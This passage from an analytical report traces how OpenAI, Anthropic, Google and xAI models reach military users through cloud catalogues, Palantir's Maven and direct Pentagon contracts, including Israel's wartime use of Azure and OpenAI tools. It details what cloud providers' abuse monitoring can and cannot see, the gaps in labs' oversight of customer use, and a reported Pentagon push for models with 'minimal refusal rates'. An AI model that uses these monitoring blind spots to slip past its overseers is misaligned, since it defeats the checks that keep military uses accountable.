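In June 2026, 16 months after clearing Microsoft's GPT service for secret data, the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI's models as replacements for Claude in Maven. A model can therefore be available on a military network through one cloud (level 2 of the six-level scale) while officers who use a particular targeting platform still cannot select it.

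### Africa Command's purchase

In September 2024 Africa Command, which directs American military operations in most of Africa, including strikes in Somalia, sought to buy Azure services from Microsoft without considering other vendors. In a document explaining the choice, obtained by The Intercept, the command called access to OpenAI's tools "essential" and wrote that without Microsoft's AI services it would struggle to extract "actionable insights" from its data. The Defense Information Systems Agency approved the purchase for less than $15 million. That sum covered cloud services generally, so it does not show how much the command spent on AI.

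The Intercept described this as the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI's products by an American combatant command. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, had evaluated the safety of OpenAI's systems. She called the purchase "extremely alarming" because such tools often invent information. Her concern is reasonable if analysts planned to use them on intelligence, but the command gave few details of its plans. The command also had a reason to exaggerate its need for Microsoft's tools, because it had to justify buying them without competition.

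OpenAI said it did "not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft. The statement was probably accurate, because the command was Microsoft's customer. A military may therefore have a lab's models even when the lab denies a partnership with it.

The purchase establishes level 2 at most. No public evidence shows that Africa Command used an OpenAI model in an operation. In *Microsoft Azure's OpenAI Service*, Heeter filed a records request with the Pentagon for its training materials and usage policies on the service. The request ended with "no responsive documents", but individual commands may still hold some.

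### What Israel's military used

Microsoft had worked with Israel's military for decades before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. During the war that followed, the military's own servers came under strain, and the military relied more on outside suppliers. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, its top IT officer, said in a 2024 presentation that AI had made operations in Gaza much more effective. The screen behind her showed the logos of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud services.

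In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published figures on this use in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), which drew on internal company data and documents and on interviews with Israeli officials and company employees. In March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the attack. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. Its use of Microsoft's computing rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

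The 200-fold increase shows that the military came to depend on these services, but the reporters did not publish the starting level. An office that went from transcribing five hours of audio a week before the war to 1,000 during it would have the same increase. The figure also does not measure how many strikes the services supported.

The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure and used them heavily, along with transcription and translation tools. The company data did not show which OpenAI models it used. OpenAI makes both GPT, a frontier model, and Whisper, a much narrower model that transcribes and translates speech. If the military used GPT-4 for war intelligence in March 2024, that was combat use almost two years before Claude was used in the Caracas raid. If it used only Whisper, the raid remains the earliest known combat use of a frontier model.

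### From an intercepted call to a target

An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems described the process to the AP. The military collects phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance and compiles them on Azure, where software transcribes and translates them. He can then search the text for people giving each other directions, for example, or for a conversation between two people within a 50-page document. Analysts compare the results with Israel's in-house targeting systems, which help pinpoint a location.

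Microsoft's known part in the process is therefore transcription, translation and search. These support a live war, which is level 4 of the six-level scale. According to the public evidence, Israel's own systems proposed the people or buildings to strike, which is level 5. The Israeli military says its analysts examine the suggested targets independently, together with high-ranking officers, and that AI has helped it produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy".

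Even so, a search tool can strongly affect which targets an analyst considers. The military added about 6.8 petabytes when its data doubled to 13.6 petabytes. Telephone-quality audio takes up roughly 29 megabytes an hour, so if a tenth of the new data were calls, that would be about 24 million hours. Analysts could listen to only a tiny fraction, and the software would largely determine which calls they heard.

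Suppose that 100 of a million calls concern a planned attack, and that a search finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest, or about 1,000 calls. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged calls, about 8%, would then be relevant. An analyst can discard most of the others by listening to the original calls, but may not notice that a word was transcribed incorrectly when relying on translated transcripts.

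OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can transcribe words that nobody said. The Israeli military says a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but an intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The AP did not link those mistakes to a particular company's software.

In August 2025 a joint investigation by The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, alleged that an Israeli intelligence unit had used Azure to store and analyse vast quantities of intercepted civilian communications, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). The unit was 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence service. Capital Brief reported allegations that it also used the data to select bombing targets in Gaza. If so, Microsoft's cloud held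 evidence that officers used to choose targets, but that would not mean a Microsoft or OpenAI model recommended any of them.

### Microsoft investigates twice

Microsoft declined to comment on the AP's February findings. In May 2025 it acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to Israel's military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). After interviewing dozens of employees, reviewing documents and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) said it had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

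Microsoft also said that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry does on clouds from other providers. These are large gaps in a review of whether a military harmed anyone. Microsoft could see more of the emergency help it gave to find hostages in the weeks after 7 October, when it approved some Israeli requests and refused others.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

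The two conclusions came only four months apart. Microsoft's privacy commitments are a better explanation for the difference than the blind spots it named in May, which did not cover the storage in the Netherlands because that was on Microsoft's own cloud. Investigators examined financial records, internal documents and employees' messages, but never opened the ministry's files. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

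Microsoft acted on its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. It did not conclude that the unit had used the calls to select targets, and its investigation could hardly have settled that. Covington later completed its work without examining the contents of the military's data, and The Decoder reports that the final findings matched those of September.

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after an internal investigation into his office's dealings with the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the signs of accountability but complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended. The following month Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns (אדלסון, 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב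 צה"ל ו-8200*). The reporting channels may prove more useful than the checks, since people with inside knowledge had exposed what the first review missed.

### What a cloud provider can see

Microsoft could in principle detect some misuse of a language model without opening a customer's stored files. On commercial Azure, it automatically checks prompts and answers for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its terms. If the checks find such a pattern, Microsoft employees may read a sample. OpenAI has no access to the prompts or answers.

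Customers can apply to Microsoft for an exemption from storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate under the exemption. As of July 2025, Microsoft had switched on only some of its abuse monitoring for government customers and made them responsible for taking reasonable steps to detect violations themselves.

| Where the customer uses the model | What Microsoft can check |
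|---|---|
| Commercial Azure | Prompts and answers automatically; staff may read flagged samples |
| Commercial Azure, with an exemption | Prompts and answers automatically, without human review |
| Azure Government | Content filters run by default; some abuse monitoring is off |
| Customer's own servers | Nothing |

Microsoft probably sees no more on its secret and top secret clouds than on Azure Government. Even if it could read every prompt, it might not be able to tell that a customer was using the service for targeting. A request to translate a phone call looks the same whether the analyst is looking for a hostage or a person to bomb. But billing records show how much a customer uses a service, and a 200-fold increase during a war is at least a good reason to ask what the customer is using it for.

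### Whose rules apply

Microsoft supplies Azure OpenAI to military customers under its own product terms. OpenAI's usage policy, which prohibits customers from developing weapons or harming people, is a separate document. OpenAI can influence these customers through its contract with Microsoft and by training its models to refuse certain requests, but Microsoft decides whether to cut off a unit that breaks the rules.

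Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services prohibits use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Read literally, this bans almost any help with an air strike. But another clause requires "appropriate human oversight" of applications that may cause physical harm, which implies that some such applications are acceptable. The code has no clause specifically on weapons or military use, so a customer could reasonably be unsure whether it permits using the services to produce a ranked list of targets.

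Microsoft has also changed how it describes the code. In May 2025 it stressed the ban on inflicting harm. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* instead gave mass surveillance of civilians as its example of a prohibited use. The second description fits the decision to cut services to the Israeli unit, and it does not raise the awkward question of how a company that sells to armies can forbid all harm.

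Other labs' models may come with two sets of rules. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* stated that the model's licence governs its use, while Microsoft hosts the model and applies its privacy and security commitments. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud similarly bound the customer to Anthropic's usage policy.

When both the lab's and the cloud provider's rules apply, a customer must follow the stricter rule on each point. If the lab bans help with choosing targets and the provider bans only mass surveillance, an officer who uses the model to rank missile batteries as targets breaks only the lab's rules. The provider may be able to detect this use but has no rule of its own against it, and the lab, which would want to object, cannot see the prompts.

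### Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to Israel's military under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. The contract predates ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which shows that a computing contract can outlast several generations of AI. Mednick and colleagues did not publish usage figures for either company like those they published for Microsoft, so their investigation does not establish whether Israel used Gemini or a model on Amazon's cloud in combat.

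In the United States, Google Distributed Cloud, which has Level 6 authorization, can run on disconnected machines in the customer's building. Google would see as little of what happens on those machines as Microsoft sees of software on a customer's servers. Google's direct agreement with the Pentagon also covers Gemini's use on classified networks, so there is public evidence of that use beyond the cloud authorization.

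Amazon hosts the secret-level environment in which Palantir first offered Claude. Its Bedrock service, much like Microsoft's catalogue, offers models from competing labs. Amazon's position is unusual mainly because Maven itself runs on its cloud, so Amazon can earn money from a model's military use whether an officer reaches the model through Bedrock or through Palantir's software.

### A catalogue as a warning of combat use

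Cloud contracts lead to a great deal of use but rarely name a task, which makes it hard for an outsider to predict combat use from them. The agreement between OpenAI and Anduril was also a weak guide, since it named a specific military task but apparently led to no fielded product.

They also cover so many models that a listing reveals little about any one of them. Take the earlier example in which 20% of models later see combat, and suppose that 90% of those models were in a military cloud catalogue beforehand, as were 80% of the others. A listing then raises the probability only slightly:

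(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

A model's absence from every military catalogue would be more informative, lowering the probability to about 11%. But the largest American labs all have models on at least one government cloud, so this test rules out few of them.

OpenAI had no agreement with the Israeli military for outsiders to observe. The AP's report appeared 11 months after the peak it described, too late to warn of combat use. Purchasing documents can provide earlier notice, as Africa Command's did within four weeks. But that document was marked for only the government and its contractors, and the public learned of it because The Intercept obtained a copy.

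## Direct contracts with the labs, and what public records show

Direct contracts between labs and the Pentagon should be easier to follow than models in a cloud catalogue, because the lab is a party to the deal. The main contracts are four awards from the summer of 2025 and a series of agreements in 2026 for classified networks. Outsiders can usually learn which lab signed and when, but rarely what the military does with the model.

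### Four awards of up to $200 million

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made an award to OpenAI on 16 June 2025 and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. In its July release, CDAO (2025) wrote that the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows" for various missions. It also wanted the labs to better understand national security needs.

All four awards are prototype "other transaction" agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that the Pentagon uses these flexible but binding agreements to fund research and prototypes without following all the rules for ordinary contracts.

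| Lab | Date in 2025 | Name in the Pentagon's notice | Announced value | Committed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | 14 July | Anthropic PBC | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Google | 14 July | Google Public Sector LLC | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| xAI | 14 July | AIQ Phase LLC | $200 million | $1,999,998 |

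The Pentagon therefore committed about $8 million at first, or 1% of the $800 million total. Breaking Defense pointed out that the rest depended on whether the Pentagon exercised its options. Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), puts the full figure in the headline and explains only in the text that it is a ceiling.

The Department of Defense's official notice, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists an award to AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, with the same value and purpose as the other two awards that day, and does not mention xAI. Since CDAO's release names xAI instead, AIQ Phase must be the name under which xAI signed. A search of the notices for "xAI" would have missed the award.

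Later spending is harder to follow. On 31 March 2026, a month after OpenAI agreed to classified use, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial site's copy of the federal record for OpenAI's award, still showed only $2.0 million committed. The award's potential value had risen by one dollar, and its end date had moved to June 2027. The Pentagon may be paying for the classified work under another agreement, or the record may be incomplete.

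In October 2025 OpenAI received $3.5 million from Cyber Command for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. The phrase probably means teaching staff to use the software. This much less well-known deal committed more money than the prototype award, though the prototype award had a far larger announced value. Neither measure shows which agreement is closer to combat.

### What the labs agreed to build

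The 2025 notices describe all four projects in almost the same words, as prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's own examples were closer to office work, such as analysing data on purchasing programmes and supporting cyber defence, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the labs agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and automated decision-making. All four agreements also provide for the labs and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

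Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The documents support her point about close cooperation, but they are weaker evidence about targeting because the stated purposes are broad and the Pentagon blacked out much of the detail.

Biddle also writes that the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. That may be true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose classified agreements came later. It cannot be entirely true of Anthropic, because Claude was available on Palantir's secret-level system eight months before Anthropic's award. Little is known yet about what the labs delivered under the 2025 awards.

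### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

xAI was the first of the other three labs to reach an agreement for classified systems. A defence official confirmed the deal on 23 February 2026 to Axios, whose *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI accepted "all lawful use". Axios describes Claude as the only model until then on the systems for the military's most sensitive work. Microsoft's GPT service had been cleared for secret and top secret data a year earlier, so Axios was presumably describing what the military had in use rather than what it was allowed to use.

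OpenAI signed on 27 February, hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Google followed on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended its existing Pentagon contract to include API access, which lets other software send prompts to Gemini. A direct contract can therefore supply a model to programs that other companies built.

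Google's terms are known only from an anonymous source. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, summarising a report by The Information, describes an understanding that the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Under the reported terms, Google cannot veto how the government uses its models. If the report is accurate, Google obtained wording similar to Anthropic's two limits but gave up the power to enforce it.

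On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including these three labs. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The announcement did not disclose payments or start dates. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that one of the eight, the start-up Reflection, had not yet released a model to the public.

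In the letter, Warren (2026) complained that Congress knew nothing of the terms beyond "lawful operational use". She asked for the full contracts and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same language. The question matters because the announcement would not distinguish a lab that had negotiated a real limit from one that had accepted everything.

### What OpenAI's agreement permits

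OpenAI published parts of its February agreement with the Pentagon, so outsiders can examine its terms more closely than those of the other labs' agreements. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety procedures. The published terms would allow an officer to ask GPT for a ranked list of missile batteries, as long as a person makes every decision that law or policy reserves for people. That request is level 5 on the six-level scale (nominating or ranking targets).

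Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that such lists automate targeting even though they fall outside the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. He was commenting on Israeli systems and Claude, but his point also applies to OpenAI's terms.

**Weapons.** The agreement bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the prohibition is only as strict as those rules. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren asked the Pentagon how it decides what is appropriate and pointed out that no law forbids lethal autonomous weapons. If policy allowed a drone to choose its own targets within a set area, the clause would not stop GPT from directing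 it.

OpenAI relies on cloud hosting to fill this gap. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, whereas its models run only in the cloud. The argument works for an interceptor that must correct its course many times a second, and for a drone that has lost its data link. It is less convincing for a drone with a good connection, because a model in a data centre could pick a target and send the coordinates within seconds.

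OpenAI also says that later changes in law or policy cannot weaken these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published text gives a date for the directive's testing requirements but not for the phrase about human control, though an unpublished section may settle the matter.

**Surveillance.** The first published version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data the government has bought, which was one of Amodei's main concerns. The ban doesn't cover incidental surveillance, in which Americans' data is collected during other work, and Warren asked whether the eight companies' agreements allow it.

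These limits hardly affect combat abroad. Another addition might, because it requires a new agreement before Pentagon intelligence agencies "like the NSA" can use OpenAI's services. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the imagery side of Maven, would presumably need one too. Central Command staff would not, unless they worked for one of those agencies.

To enforce its limits, OpenAI runs its own safety software alongside the models, including classifiers, programs that flag prohibited prompts or answers. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government. OpenAI expects these arrangements to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. If they work as described, OpenAI can see far more of how its models are used than Anthropic could with Claude Gov.

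OpenAI's published terms do not mention integrators, but officers in Maven use GPT through Palantir's software. It is unclear whether OpenAI's classifiers and staff cover that use. The presidential memo of June 2026 requires suppliers to get approval before modifying a model the military depends on, which could also slow OpenAI in tightening its safeguards. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic might discourage it from doing so.

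### The clause about refusals

A version of OpenAI's expanded contract, released to The Intercept, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version on 6 February. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied ever accepting the phrase "minimal refusal rates". The company said the phrase came from a Pentagon draft and the two sides removed it.

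A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that within hours. A Pentagon spokesman later agreed with OpenAI that the phrase was not in any active contract. Both denials are specific, so the phrase was probably dropped. The document still shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon redacted all the text beneath it.

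Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took "minimal refusal" to mean few or no safeguards. A less alarming reading is possible, since a model that refuses every question about weapons would be of little use even to an officer planning how to avoid civilian deaths. Scale AI retrained Llama for much the same reason. Because the text is missing, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of refusal the Pentagon wanted to remove.

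### Direct contract or platform first

The labs did not all enter the military by the same route.

| Lab | Earlier integrator or cloud route | Direct award | Direct agreement for classified use | Known to be in Maven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Palantir and Amazon, November 2024 | July 2025 | None; talks failed | From late 2024 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft and Palantir, August 2024 | June 2025 | 27 February 2026 | By September 2026 |
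| xAI | None known | July 2025 | By 23 February 2026 | By September 2026 |
| Google | None known for Gemini | July 2025 | 27 April 2026 | By October 2026 |

Anthropic received its direct award after Claude had entered an integrator's platform, while xAI and Google received theirs before their models had entered one. OpenAI's models were available to Palantir through Microsoft's cloud before OpenAI's direct award, but entered Maven only after it. The order probably depended more on timing than on the labs. In 2024 the labs had no classified agreements of their own, but Palantir and Microsoft could offer classified hosting. By 2026 the Pentagon was looking for replacements for Claude and negotiated directly with each lab.

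The direct agreements gave outsiders several months' notice that these models might appear in Maven. Emil Michael confirmed on 10 September, about six and a half months after the February agreements, that Maven users had ChatGPT and Grok. The first dated confirmation for Google's models was Sankar's October interview, five and a half months after Google's agreement.

No publicly known combat use can be traced to a direct contract alone. The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed Claude's use in the Venezuela raid to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, and Claude was part of Maven in the war with Iran. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also used Claude, separately from Palantir, to analyse imagery and other intelligence. This could be an exception if it included support for live operations, but the guide does not connect it with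 any, and the Pentagon could have obtained the model through Amazon's cloud rather than directly from Anthropic.

Since 2026, it has become harder to attribute military use of a model to either a direct contract or an integrator, because OpenAI, Google and xAI now have both direct agreements and models in Maven. If an officer uses Grok in Maven during a raid, xAI's direct agreement may have been necessary for that use, even though Palantir's software made it practical.

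Other direct contracts are for office work. Kelley (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot service, opened with Gemini in December 2025 and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the new ChatGPT service is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, and that staff can use it to fill in travel forms. Direct agreements are therefore not always a step towards targeting, and GenAI.mil has far more users than Maven.

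### Where an outsider can look

Each working day, the Pentagon announces new contracts worth $7.5 million or more. OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command was too small to be included. Federal award databases include smaller sums, but Pentagon entries generally appear after a 90-day delay, and officials can leave out awards whose disclosure would endanger national security. OpenAI's entry is also inconsistent, listing Las Vegas as the place of work beside a description that puts most of the work in the Washington area.

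Subcontract reports are the natural place to look for a lab that sells through an integrator. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, a contractor must report each subcontract that it awards directly and that exceeds a threshold ($30,000 in 2024). It does not have to report companies further down the chain, or general supply agreements that benefit several of its contracts.

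Prototype agreements fall outside most of those rules. HigherGov lists no subcontracts under the awards to OpenAI, xAI (*HQ08832590015*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) or Google (*HQ08832590013*). The labs may have done all the work themselves or used suppliers that nobody had to report.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily contract notices | Contractor, ceiling, first commitment of money | Smaller awards, suppliers |
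| Award databases | Later payments, extensions | Secret awards, specific tasks |
| Subcontract reports | Companies hired directly by the main contractor | Lower tiers, general supply agreements |
| Documents released under freedom of information law | Contract terms | Redacted details; often months late |
| Company announcements | The model and the platform | Customer, unit, task |

### Following Palantir's Maven contract

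Palantir's $480 million Maven contract shows how a model supplier can go unidentified in public. When the Army awarded the contract in May 2024, the public could see the contractor, the product and the maximum value, but nobody had named a frontier lab.

When Palantir added Claude to AIP that November, the companies did not link the addition to any contract. The Army was still buying a platform from Palantir, so adding a model did not require a new award to Anthropic. Palantir also sold AIP to other customers, so its arrangement with Anthropic could plausibly count as a general supply agreement, which Palantir would not have to report. If Palantir bought access to Claude through Amazon, Anthropic was also outside the reporting rule because it was one step further down the supply chain.

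The 2025 increase in the contract's ceiling could pay for more users, more computing or more use of language models, and the new total doesn't show which. CDAO gave a better clue in its July release on the four $200 million direct awards, where it said that Pentagon staff could also use generative AI models embedded in several existing platforms, including Maven. It did not name the models.

Even when the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026, someone following the contract would have seen no change of supplier.

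In Maven's early years, researchers such as those at Tech Inquiry could link Amazon's and Microsoft's subcontracts to the project through other subcontracts under the same deals. When a general-purpose model is sold as part of a software licence, there are no comparable records linking it to a project.

### Contracts as evidence of future use

No published study appears to have tested whether military contracts predict which AI models will be used in combat. Analysts have mostly tried to infer the Pentagon's intentions from officials' statements and the text of contracts. Warren, for example, took Michael's promise of "absolute decision superiority" to suggest that the Pentagon intended to use the eight companies' tools for tasks such as choosing targets.

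She may well be right about the Pentagon's aims, but Michael's words do not help predict which company's technology will reach a targeting cell, because he was describing the whole set of agreements, including Oracle's cloud computing and a start-up without a public model. The 2025 notices do not help either. They gave almost identical purposes for four labs, but Claude is the only one of those labs' models known to have supported an American military operation within a year.

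More specific information would make contracts better predictors. Warren asked which AI tools the Pentagon uses in target selection, how it checks their accuracy, and how it decides which model to use for a given task. If the Pentagon gave dated answers for each model, an analyst could start to compare the contracts' terms with what the military did.
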